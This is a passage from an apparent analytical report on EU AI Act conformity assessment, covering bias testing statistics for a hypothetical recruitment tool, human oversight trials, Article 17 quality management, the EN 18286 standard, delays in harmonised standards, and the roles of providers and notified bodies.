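| Transparency | 6 | 2 | Explanations of outputs, visual highlighting of relevant input |
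| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 3 | 2 | Gaps in the data, fairness metrics for protected groups |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2 | 1 | Energy use |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 | |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 | |
| Risk management | 8 | 1 | Anomalies after release |
| Technical documentation | 4 | 1 | Evidence of performance |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 | |

About one method in five is a test, and six of the 13 tests have the final product among their targets. These proportions depend partly on how finely the researchers divided each subject, and the researchers describe their mapping as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. Accountability and quality management have no tests, which is unsurprising because both concern how a company organises its work. Human oversight also has no tests, a more serious gap because Article 14 is about what people can actually do with the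 system.

Several of the 13 tests are also worded much like controls. In one, the assessor determines whether the provider has tested resilience by introducing faults, and in another, whether it conducts adversarial testing. An assessor could answer both from a signed report without looking at how the system performed. The mapping has no separate test of how often a system is right. Under accuracy, it lists only calibration, which compares a system's stated confidence with how often it is correct. Overall performance appears under technical documentation, as evidence for the provider to compile.

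The researchers applied the mapping to a system under development with Scania, a Swedish vehicle manufacturer. The system monitors messages between a vehicle's electronic components and flags likely cyberattacks. The AI Act lists vehicle law in Section B of Annex I, so its requirements would apply to a system built into a vehicle only through the vehicle sector's own rules, but the example still shows what the method produces.

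Some entries in the case study report finished work. The team ran early models under heavy simulated traffic and attacked the system with manipulated messages. Other entries are instructions for later, such as monitoring for changes in network traffic and adding a simpler backup system. Under fairness, the team balanced the attack data, which may improve detection but has nothing to do with discrimination between people. The performance entry lists detection rate, delay under heavy traffic and robustness to noise as things to report, but the case study gives no results or thresholds for them, so a reader cannot tell whether the system is good enough.

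*Navigating AI Conformity* (Von Zahn et al., 2025) describes prototype software, built after interviews with experts, that partly automates the assessment of a system's fairness, explainability and performance. Someone still has to choose the metrics and decide what result is acceptable. The software is meant to help a system's owner explain the results to outsiders such as regulators. It shows conformity alongside performance, which is useful where the two conflict, as when the recruitment company removed postcodes and lost some accuracy. Five focus groups evaluated the design. Their opinions are evidence that people find such software useful, but not that its assessments are correct.

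### A bias test for the recruitment tool

Suppose the recruitment company wants to know whether its tool puts women at a disadvantage. It takes 800 applications that its developers have never used, 600 from men and 200 from women. It counts applicants as selected if the tool places them on the first page of the list. Before the test, the company decides that the selection rate for women must be at least 0.8 times the rate for men. The 0.8 threshold comes from a rule of thumb in US employment practice, and the AI Act does not require or endorse it.

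The tool selects 180 of the 600 men (30%) and 50 of the 200 women (25%). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or 0.83, which is above the threshold.

However, the company wants to know about everyone the tool will rank in future, and a different 800 applicants would have given a somewhat different ratio. A 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this creates. The method behind it produces a range that contains the true ratio in about 95 out of 100 repeated samples. If the tool selects *a* of *n* women and *b* of *m* men, the usual approximation is:

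standard error = √(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*b* − 1/*m*)

interval = ratio × e^(± 1.96 × standard error)

With the company's figures, the standard error is √(1/50 − 1/200 + 1/180 − 1/600), or about 0.137. The interval runs from 0.64 to 1.09.

The true ratio could therefore plausibly be well below 0.8, or slightly in women's favour. The company has shown neither that the tool meets its threshold nor that it fails to. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would narrow to about 0.77 to 0.91, which still extends below 0.8. The company would need about 35,000 applicants to raise the lower end to 0.8, nearly three times its test set of 12,000.

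A sample of 800 was too small. Even if the tool had selected exactly 30% of both groups, the interval would have run from 0.78 to 1.28. A provider can do this calculation before it trains the tool and set aside enough data for the test.

A large difference can be clear even in a small group. The tool's measured accuracy was 78% overall but 61% for the 310 people with long career breaks. The 95% interval for the 61% is about 56% to 66%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

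The Act does not specify whether the measured ratio or the lower end of the interval must reach the threshold. The choice matters a lot because, if the tool's true ratio were 0.7, it would still score 0.8 or more in nearly one in five tests of this size. The calculation also assumes that applicants' results are independent of each other, which is not quite true of a ranking because the first page has limited room.

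### Which kind of fairness to measure

The ratio of selection rates measures demographic parity. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes a dashboard that also shows other metrics, including equalised opportunity and equalised odds. These two compare people whom recruiters treated alike, and they can lead to a different conclusion about the same tool.

Suppose recruiters had interviewed 150 of the 600 men and 40 of the 200 women. The tool selects 120 of those 150 men and 32 of those 40 women, which is 80% of each group. It therefore achieves equalised opportunity exactly, although its ratio of selection rates is still 0.83. Equalised odds also requires equal selection rates among the people recruiters turned down. The tool selects 60 of those 450 men (13%) and 18 of those 160 women (11%), so it narrowly fails to achieve equalised odds.

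Equalised opportunity uses the recruiters' decisions as the correct answers. If those recruiters overlooked good female applicants, a tool that overlooks the same women can get a perfect score. Demographic parity avoids this problem but does not account for any real difference in qualifications between the men and women who applied.

No tool can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, as Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) note in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A provider that calculates several fairness measures can usually find one that makes its system look good. Article 9(8) limits this by requiring the provider to define the metric before the test, but the rule works only if the provider can prove when it chose the metric, which a dated test plan would do.

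### Testing until something passes

Developers usually try many versions of a system and keep the best, which makes a passed test less convincing than it looks. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of its tool. All of them are inadequate, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one passes is:

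1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The company may be honest and still produce a report that looks the same as one for a good tool that passed on the first attempt. In practice, versions of one tool are similar and tend to pass or fail together, so the chance would probably be between 5% and 64%.

An assessor can allow for lucky passes only if the log includes the failed attempts. If the log lists 20 attempts, the assessor can ask for stronger evidence, such as a test that an inadequate version has only a 0.25% chance of passing. That keeps the chance of any lucky pass among the 20 below 5%. Annex IV requires test logs and signed reports but does not specifically mention abandoned versions. A provider that wants its result to be credible should record every attempt, including the version, data, metric, threshold and outcome.

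The other protection is a final test set that the developers have not touched. The Act distinguishes validation data, which developers use to tune a system, from testing data, which provide an "independent evaluation" before release. The distinction depends on how developers use the data. If a version fails on the test set and they adjust it and test it on the same set again, they have begun to tune the system to that set. The score may then rise without any improvement for future applicants.

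The provider could give the final test set to someone outside the development team, who would run the test after the developers choose a version. If that version fails, the provider needs fresh data for the next final test. Collecting this data is expensive, particularly for small groups such as people with long career breaks.

The recruitment company plans to test every update on the same 12,000 applications. This makes versions easy to compare, but the developers will soon know the set well. The company could keep this set for comparisons and add a new sample of recent applications for each release.

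### Language models that give different answers

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the recruitment tool may give the same CV a different score each time. The company can change the settings to reduce the randomness, but small differences in how servers process a request can still change the score. Since Article 9(6) requires consistent performance, the provider has to test how much the scores vary.

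A test that scores every application once can miss variation between runs. Suppose an applicant close to the cut-off appears on the first page in 60% of runs. Two runs will then give different results for that applicant 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Across hundreds of applicants, these differences may largely cancel out, so the selection rates for men and women would look stable even though chance largely decided the outcome for people near the cut-off.

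The company could score each test application ten times and report how many applicants move on or off the first page. This would hardly narrow the bias test's interval of 0.64 to 1.09, because the ten runs would still cover only the same 800 applicants.

Averaging several runs makes the scores steadier. If scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of 16 runs has a standard deviation of 1 point (4 ÷ √16). But a test of averaged scores is valid only if the product on sale also averages 16 runs for every applicant. Otherwise, the provider could test a steadier tool than the one it sells. Averaging 16 runs takes about 16 times as much computing as a single run.

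Because results vary randomly, a provider can also rerun a failed version unchanged until it passes. The log therefore needs to include every run, with the language model's version and settings. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour of generative AI adds to the uncertainty about compliance, but none of their 66 methods requires repeated runs on the same input.

### Human oversight without real users

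An assessor can check human oversight with a list of questions, such as whether the overseer has had training, whether they know that people tend to trust AI too much, and whether there is a stop button. Langer and colleagues contrast this checklist with an empirical test, in which people oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice and correct bad outputs. The checklist is cheap, but only the empirical test can establish that oversight works. The test is expensive and needs specialists in user research. Its results may not apply in another workplace, and it is unclear how often a provider should repeat it.

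The researchers suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. Testing only then would miss some of the worst cases. The first version of the recruitment tool could have passed every item on a checklist, yet recruiters in the company's trial mostly interviewed only people from the first page. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

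In the Scania case study, the entry on manual override records that engineers and operators can overrule the system during development. This ability is useful for building the system but is little evidence of how well the people who later rely on it will oversee it.

The recruitment company at least used real recruiters in its trials, but it measured how far down the list they looked, and a recruiter can look at 50 applications without noticing that the tool has misjudged one. A stronger trial would plant errors, for example by moving some well-qualified applicants to the third page, and count how many the recruiters find. It would also include lists without planted errors, to show how often recruiters overrule a good ranking.

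*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, recommends comparing arrangements including people working alone, people who see the AI's prediction, and people who also see reasons linked to evidence. It proposes assigning the interfaces at random and recording decision time, corrections and the severity of errors. More overruling is not necessarily better, since in a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms by Hoffman and colleagues, which the review cites, more frequent exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires.

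A company without access to recruiters might have its own staff, or even a language model, stand in for them. Its staff probably know the tool's weaknesses better than customers do, and they have no deadline for filling a real vacancy. A language model may not get bored or rushed as a recruiter does. Such trials can find a confusing button, but they are poor evidence of how much recruiters will rely on the tool's ranking.

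Results can also go out of date when the tool improves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting at the company Jobindex, cites earlier evidence that recruiters can "fall asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters in that research benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when given higher-quality AI. Recruiters might therefore supervise a more accurate version of the recruitment tool less carefully, so the company should repeat its oversight trial after a major improvement in accuracy.

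Even an attentive recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time cannot see that the tool selects 25% of women and 30% of men across hundreds of applications. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which someone monitors results across many cases and can have the system changed. The tool's provider would have to test whether the selection rates for women and men reach someone with the power to act on them.

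As with bias, the provider should decide in advance what counts as success, such as recruiters finding at least 70% of the planted errors. Langer and colleagues argue that without testable standards, a company could justify almost any form of oversight after the fact. If recruiters in the trial have ten minutes for each list and an employer's recruiters have two, the result is weak evidence of how well that employer's recruiters will catch errors. The provider can run the trial under realistic time pressure and state in the instructions how much time recruiters need, but the employer decides whether they get it.

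## Quality management and technical standards

A test report covers one version of a system. The recruitment company plans to release two versions a year, and an assessor cannot tell from a good report on the first whether the company will test the third as carefully. To judge that, the assessor has to examine who in the company decides that a version is ready, what evidence that person needs, and what happens when a test fails.

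Conformity assessment under the AI Act covers both the AI system and the organisation that provides it. Most of Articles 9 to 15 concern the system, while Article 17 requires every provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, which is a set of written policies, procedures and instructions. One quality management system can cover several AI systems, but each AI system needs its own technical documentation.

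A well-run company can still release a bad tool, perhaps because nobody there realised that career breaks would matter. One careful engineer can also produce a good tool at a badly run company, but the next version may be worse if that engineer leaves. Checking the organisation is therefore most useful for judging future versions. It also matters for past tests, because an assessor can rarely establish afterwards whether a company set its threshold before testing or logged its failed attempts unless a procedure required staff to record this.

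### What Article 17 requires during development

Article 17(1) requires a quality management system to include 13 aspects. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*, the Commission's online copy of the amended text, lists them as (a) to (m). Six of them most directly affect how staff build and change a system. The rules in the table's last column are invented.

| Point | What the provider must put in writing | A rule the recruitment company might adopt |
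|---|---|---|
| (a) | A strategy for complying with the Act, including how to manage changes | Nobody switches to a new language model before the compliance manager has reviewed the change |
| (b) | Methods for design, design control and design verification | Someone who did not write the design checks it against the requirements before coding starts |
| (c) | Methods for development, quality control and quality assurance | A second engineer approves every change to the scoring code |
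| (d) | Tests before, during and after development, and their frequency | The bias test runs every month and before each release |
| (f) | Data management, from collection and labelling to storage and retention | Every data set has a named owner and a record of the customers who supplied it |
| (m) | The responsibilities of management and other staff | Only the managing director can release a version that failed a test, and must give reasons in writing |

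Design verification means checking a design against its specification. Quality control means checking finished work for faults, while quality assurance means trying to make faults less likely.

The other seven points cover technical standards, risk management, monitoring after release, reporting of serious incidents, communication with authorities and customers, record-keeping, and resources. The point on resources includes security of supply, which matters to a company whose product would stop working if another firm withdrew its language model.

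Article 17 lists the subjects that quality management procedures must cover but specifies very little of their content. Under point (d), the provider must document how often it tests, but the Act sets no minimum frequency. The list also does not require the person who approves a release to be independent of the people who built the AI system. The main constraint is the article's opening sentence, which requires the quality management system as a whole to ensure compliance with the Act.

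### Small firms, banks and makers of regulated products

Under Article 17(2), a provider implements these aspects in proportion to the size of its organisation. The Omnibus added a specific mention of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps. Every provider must still keep "the degree of rigour and the level of protection" needed for its systems to comply. If the recruitment company has 40 employees, one person can be both compliance manager and data set owner, but the company can't skip the bias test for lack of staff.

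Article 63 goes further and lets some firms comply with certain elements of the quality management system in a simplified way. Before the Omnibus, only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, had this option. It is now open to all SMEs that have no "partner" or "linked" enterprises. Under the EU's SME definition, a partner is broadly a firm that owns at least 25% of the company or is at least 25% owned by it, although some investors, such as venture capital companies, do not normally count. The recruitment company would lose the option if a large software group bought 30% of it. Small mid-caps don't have the option.

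The Commission must issue guidelines on which elements a firm may simplify, but Article 63 sets no deadline. Firms that want to start before the guidelines are published can consult a guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. It covers compliance strategy, design, development, testing, standards, data and risk management, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

Under Article 17(4), financial institutions meet the duty to set up a quality management system by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. They must still meet the Act's own requirements for risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system can therefore rely on its general governance rules for design control and data management, although it must take any harmonised standards into account.

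Makers of regulated products, such as medical devices, may add the aspects required by Article 17 to the quality management system that their sector's law already requires. The Commission must publish guidelines on this by 1 August 2027. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where product laws already give people the same level of protection as the AI Act, so that parts of the Act, including Article 17, can apply in a reduced form.

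### What EN 18286 requires at each stage

EN 18286:2026 is the European standard for quality management under the AI Act. It comes from CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the standards for high-risk systems. They issued a draft for public comment on 30 October 2025, according to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July. BSI, the British standards body, announced the publication on 24 July in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). On 14 October, the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

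The following table is based on CEN-CENELEC's draft, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), and the final version may differ in detail. For example, judging by the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), its scope no longer mentions improving the quality management system.

| Stage | What the provider does under the draft |
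|---|---|
| Inception | Determines the intended purpose and considers consulting people whose rights the system may affect |
| Requirements and design | Translates the law into requirements that are complete, unambiguous, consistent and possible to check, then writes specifications that meet them |
| Data | Sets up procedures for planning, collecting, labelling and storing data, and for destroying or archiving data no longer in use |
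| Testing | Writes test plans with limits for accepting the results, makes the tests reproducible and completes validation before release |
| Bought-in components | Selects suppliers by written criteria, monitors them and keeps what they supply under the control of its own quality management system |
| Release | Links each version to its documentation and to the businesses that received it |
| Changes | Reviews planned and unintended changes for new risks |
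| Use | Monitors the system, reports serious incidents within 2, 10 or 15 days depending on the type, and corrects the causes of failures |

The work on requirements probably influences development the most. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which an engineer can't program or test. Under the draft, the recruitment company has to turn this into a requirement it can check, for example that the top quarter of the tool's list includes at least 75% of the applicants whom recruiters interviewed. However, the company only has to review and approve its requirements before the system goes on the market, not before design begins, so it could build the tool first and then approve requirements that the tool already meets.

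The company will find the rule on bought-in components difficult to follow. It must keep the language model under its own quality management system, but it can't stop the maker from changing the model. It can insist on a fixed version, run acceptance tests on each new one and keep the records. These steps let the company control which model goes into the product, but not how the maker builds it.

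Many companies already hold certificates for other management standards. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The European Commission decided that it could not serve for Article 17 because its objective and its understanding of risk differ from the Act's. In the EN 18286 draft, risk means the probability and severity of harm, including harm to people's health and fundamental rights. International management standards usually define risk in terms of uncertainty, which can include anything that might stop a company from reaching its goals. The draft adapts several clauses from ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company has already done some of the work, but its certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

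### How the presumption of conformity works

A standard acquires legal effect in stages:

1. The Commission requests the standard, and CEN and CENELEC accept the request.
2. JTC 21 writes a draft, the public comments on it, and the national standards bodies vote.
3. The Commission checks whether the finished standard satisfies the request and the Act.
4. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. Until then, following the standard has no special legal effect.
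5. A provider follows the standard's mandatory clauses and lists the standard in its technical documentation.
6. Authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements that those clauses cover.

An authority can still rebut the presumption with evidence that the provider does not comply. It also ends if the Commission withdraws the standard's citation. The Commission can attach restrictions to a citation, so a provider needs to read the citation decision as well as the standard.

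Annex ZA of the standard lists which clauses correspond to which parts of the Act. In the draft, these parts are all 13 points of Article 17(1), the monitoring duty in Article 72, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. For risk management, the annex adds the condition that the provider must use a system that complies with Article 9.

The draft annex marks the proportionality rule in Article 17(2) as "not covered", so a small firm that scales down its procedures gets no presumption that it has done so by the right amount. The annex also omits the requirements on data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in Articles 10 and 12 to 15.

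It isn't entirely clear that EN 18286 creates a formal presumption of conformity even for Article 17. Article 40(1) of the Act creates the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) also describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, although it requests a standard on Article 17. The Omnibus mentions a presumption for both sections, but in a passage about future standards that combine the AI Act with product laws. Authorities will probably accept EN 18286 as good evidence of compliance with Article 17, since the Commission requested and cited it for that purpose.

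A provider can follow the draft standard and still sell an inaccurate or unfair tool, because the standard requires test plans to contain "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" but lets the provider choose them. Suppose the recruitment company requires at least 55% accuracy for every group. Its tool passes with 78% overall and 61% for people with long career breaks. The tool still puts those people at a disadvantage, even though the company planned the test, made it reproducible and kept the results.

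Neither the draft EN 18286 nor the Act sets a figure, so an assessor who thinks 55% is too low has to argue from Articles 10 and 15 of the Act. The draft does define quality as meeting the Act's requirements, and a provider that doesn't rely on harmonised standards for Articles 9 to 15 must have objective evidence that it meets each one. One could therefore object that this company has not really followed the standard, but that objection also depends on what the Act requires.

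CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as one of the first building blocks of a larger set, which is more plausible than its claim that the standard "changes everything".

### The standards that are still missing

The Commission's 2025 request covers ten areas. JTC 21 has divided the work somewhat differently, and the list below follows the overview in the EN 18286 draft. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

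| Subject | Draft | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Article 9 |
| Quality and governance of data sets | prEN 18284 | Article 10 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Article 10(2)(f) and (g) |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Articles 12 to 14 |
| Technical detail on logging | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Article 12 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Article 15 |
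| Testing of language and image systems | prEN ISO/IEC 23282 and prEN 18281 | Article 15 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Article 15 |
| Conformity assessment | | Article 43 |

All of these were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research note. The recruitment company can use a cited standard to organise its work, but it has to justify its own choices about accuracy and bias.

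The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays, and they missed the deadline. In June 2025, the Commission replaced the request and set a new deadline of 31 August, ten weeks later. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too. In October 2025, they adopted emergency measures to finish by the fourth quarter of 2026, including direct publication of some drafts after a positive first vote, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *prEN 18286 (QMS) enters public enquiry*.

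The delay is partly due to the difficulty of the work. The European Commission later reported that about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. The workload is also growing, because the Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards that would let manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the law covering their products together. The current request expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the duties for Annex III systems begin, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it again.

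If a standard misses its deadline, the Commission could adopt common specifications instead, but Article 41 also requires that it have no reason to expect that it can cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. Each new promise from the standards bodies makes this second condition harder to establish.

Common specifications would put more pressure on providers than harmonised standards do, because a provider that doesn't follow common specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning common specifications at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance could help the recruitment company choose a bias test, but would not create a presumption that the test is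 good enough.

### The dispute over who writes the standards

The missing standards may have to address questions such as how much a recruitment tool's results can be allowed to differ between men and women. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, objects to leaving such questions to committees whose members the public can't identify. It complained to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025 and told the Commission that its earlier answers to the group had not fully addressed the issues.

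The complaint relies on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The campaign group concludes that the drafting should be open too. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants disclose their clients. It also wants public access to minutes and working documents, and argues that a few large technology companies dominate the work.

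The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Commission cites it, so the judgments do not extend to drafts or minutes. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Commission's reading of the case law is reasonable, but the important choices have been made by the time a standard is cited. Outsiders can comment during the public enquiry, as they could on EN 18286. After citation, member states and the European Parliament can object formally, but individuals affected by an AI system, such as job applicants, cannot.

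The Commission also said that it supervises the work, with seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, and that it assesses every finished standard before citing it. But it added that it has no power to interfere in technical content as long as a standard follows the correct procedure and fits the law. Technical content is hard to separate from legal questions when a standard covers fairness. For example, a technical specification could allow women's selection rate to be as low as 0.8 times men's, but this would also be a decision about how much unequal treatment the law tolerates.

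On the balance of interests, the Commission cited a survey, launched by a JTC 21 group in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This does not refute the complaint, because the "independents" may include consultants who do not have to disclose their clients, and the Commission acknowledged that it has no official statistics and cannot see who employs the experts.

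The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, because the work takes years and needs funding. The Commission gives the European Trade Union Confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including work unrelated to AI. Still, industry does not hold every important position. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and the trade union confederation leads the group on inclusiveness.

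CEN and CENELEC sent the Ombudsman a summary of their transparency practices, which the Commission attached to its reply. Their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. Their internal rules keep working documents within the bodies involved. The Commission argued that industry has a central role because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards.

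Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write common specifications if harmonised standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights and no suitable standard is expected to be cited in the Official Journal. The 2025 standardisation request requires CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and data protection.

Under the EN 18286 draft, the provider largely decides, through its own risk management, whether a risk to people's rights is acceptable. The draft says the provider "should consider" consultation, and in a standard "should" marks a recommendation. Only an example attached to that clause calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives when developing a system to recruit or manage them. The recruitment company could therefore follow every mandatory clause up to the tool's release without speaking to any job applicants. After release, its monitoring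 must draw on feedback from the people the tool affects.

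## Who carries out the assessment: the provider or an outside body

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, providers of most systems listed in Annex III, such as recruitment tools, do the assessment themselves. An outside organisation, called a notified body, takes part mainly when a system is biometric or is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Notified bodies are mostly private firms that a member state has vetted and designated, and they charge providers for their work.

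| Type of system | Procedure | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as recruitment and credit scoring | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) whose provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Other biometric systems | Annex VII | A notified body |
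| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices | The product law's procedure, plus parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |
| AI in products under Section B of Annex I, such as machinery and vehicles | The sector's own rules | Depends on the sector |

The biometric systems in point 1 identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use such a system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*. An Annex III system that also falls under a Section A product law, such as emotion recognition software sold as a medical device, follows the product route.

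For now, providers of biometric systems cannot in practice choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. They can use internal control only if they apply standards that cover the requirements for the system itself, and the only standard cited so far covers quality management. Unless more standards or common specifications are available by December 2027, every new biometric system will need a notified body, so the delay in the standards adds to the demand for assessors.

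### Internal control

The Omnibus did not change Annex VI. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* sets out, the provider makes three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2.
3. It verifies that the design and development process, and the monitoring after release, are consistent with the technical documentation.

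At the recruitment company, the compliance manager might start by comparing the firm's procedures with the 13 aspects in Article 17. The next check is harder, because someone has to decide whether the tool complies even though it finds only 61% of the good applicants with long career breaks. For the last check, an engineer could compare the file with the code and data records. If the file says the company removes postcodes before scoring, the code should remove them.

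The company then signs the declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking, registers the tool in the EU database and starts selling it, without anyone outside the company having to read the technical documentation first.

Annex VI doesn't require new tests, a written report or an examiner from outside the development team, so the engineer who wrote the technical documentation may also approve it. A careful provider would give the assessment to someone else and record the reasons for each conclusion. The provider must keep its quality management system working and monitor the AI system after release, but Annex VI doesn't require follow-up audits or repeat checks at fixed intervals.

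### Assessment by a notified body

Suppose another company sells call-centre software that infers customers' emotions from their voices. This is a biometric use, and without standards to rely on, the company has to apply to a notified body. It may choose which one. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure:

1. The company applies for an assessment of its quality management system. It submits the procedures, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each, and declares that it has not made the same application to another notified body.
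2. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons.
3. The company applies for an assessment of the technical documentation for the software it wants to sell.
4. The notified body examines this documentation. Where its task requires it, the company must give it full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection.
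5. The notified body may demand more evidence or further tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
6. If it still can't establish whether the software complies, it may make a reasoned request for access to the model, including the relevant parameters.
7. It issues a certificate, possibly with conditions, or refuses and gives detailed reasons.
8. It audits the quality management system periodically. It can enter the premises where the company designs, develops and tests its systems, and may test the certified software again.

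If the notified body refuses a system because of its training data, it must explain what is wrong with the data, and the company must retrain the system before applying again. The company must also report planned changes that could affect compliance, so that the notified body can decide whether the changes require a new assessment.

This procedure is much stricter than internal control because an outside body can refuse to certify the system. But a notified body can issue a certificate without running the software if it finds the company's own test reports convincing. Annex VII also sets no minimum frequency for audits and no minimum number of tests.

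The notified body must exhaust all other reasonable means before it can get access to the model. Even then, the company may be unable to provide it. If the call-centre software runs on another firm's closed language model, the company doesn't have the parameters, so its contract with that firm would have to provide for access.

A notified body may also be unable to see some of the provider's data. Article 4a bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data that a provider uses to look for bias, with no exception for notified bodies. It is unclear how this fits with "full access" under Annex VII. The provider may also have had to delete the data before the assessment.

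A draft standard, prEN 18285, may settle some of the details. According to VDE, a German engineering association with its own certification business, it sets out the phases of an assessment, the evidence needed for each requirement, and the roles of the provider and the assessor.

### AI in regulated products

Products under Section A of Annex I already have assessment procedures, and the legislators did not want manufacturers to go through two. The manufacturer therefore follows the procedure in the product's own law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements for the system. The amended Article 43(3) adds these parts of Annex VII:

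- the assessment of the quality management system (point 3);
- access to data, further tests and access to the model (points 4.3 to 4.5);
- the rule on retraining (the fifth paragraph of point 4.6);
- periodic audits (point 5).

*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the product procedures differ and includes a table that matches every procedure to the product categories that can use it. The researchers work for the German Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of assessors, but write in their own names.

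Most of the product laws draw on eight standard modules, A to H, which the EU adopted in 2008. Under module A, the manufacturer checks its own production. Under module B, a notified body examines a type of product, and under module H, it audits the manufacturer's quality system. Some modules have variants, and the two laws on medical devices have their own procedures. The researchers found that each module is available for at least some products. Annex VII most closely resembles H1, a variant that combines the audit with an examination of the design. H1 is available only under the laws on lifts and cableways.

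Manufacturers can often choose between conformity assessment modules. For an AI component that keeps a lift's doors shut when there is no car behind them, the maker's options include type examination with random product checks (modules B and C2) and full quality assurance (module H). The table below shows what a notified body would have to examine under successive versions of Article 43(3).

| Version of Article 43(3) | Type examination with random checks | Full quality assurance |
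|---|---|---|
| Original Act (2024) | AI system only | AI system and organisation |
| Commission's proposal (2025) | AI system and organisation | Organisation only |
| Adopted Omnibus (2026) | AI system and organisation | AI system and organisation |

The original Act added the points on data, tests and model access to the product procedure, but did not add an audit of the quality management system. The Commission proposed to add the audit and delete those points. Jacobs and colleagues objected that a manufacturer that chose module H could then sell a product whose AI no outside body had examined. Their article appeared on 17 July 2026, a week before the Official Journal published the Omnibus, and discusses only the proposal.

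They argue that AI needs both kinds of check. An assessor can learn little from a single inspection of a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, so the assessor also has to know how the organisation deals with unexpected behaviour. Only repeated audits can show whether the organisation follows its own procedures. The argument is weaker for a system that stays the same between releases, though its users and data can still change.

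The adopted text meets this objection by requiring the audit, keeping points 4.3 to 4.5 and adding the periodic audits. In Recital 18, EU legislators described part of this as a "technical correction", which understates the change, because manufacturers that choose type examination must now undergo an audit that the original Act did not require.

### Which criticisms survive

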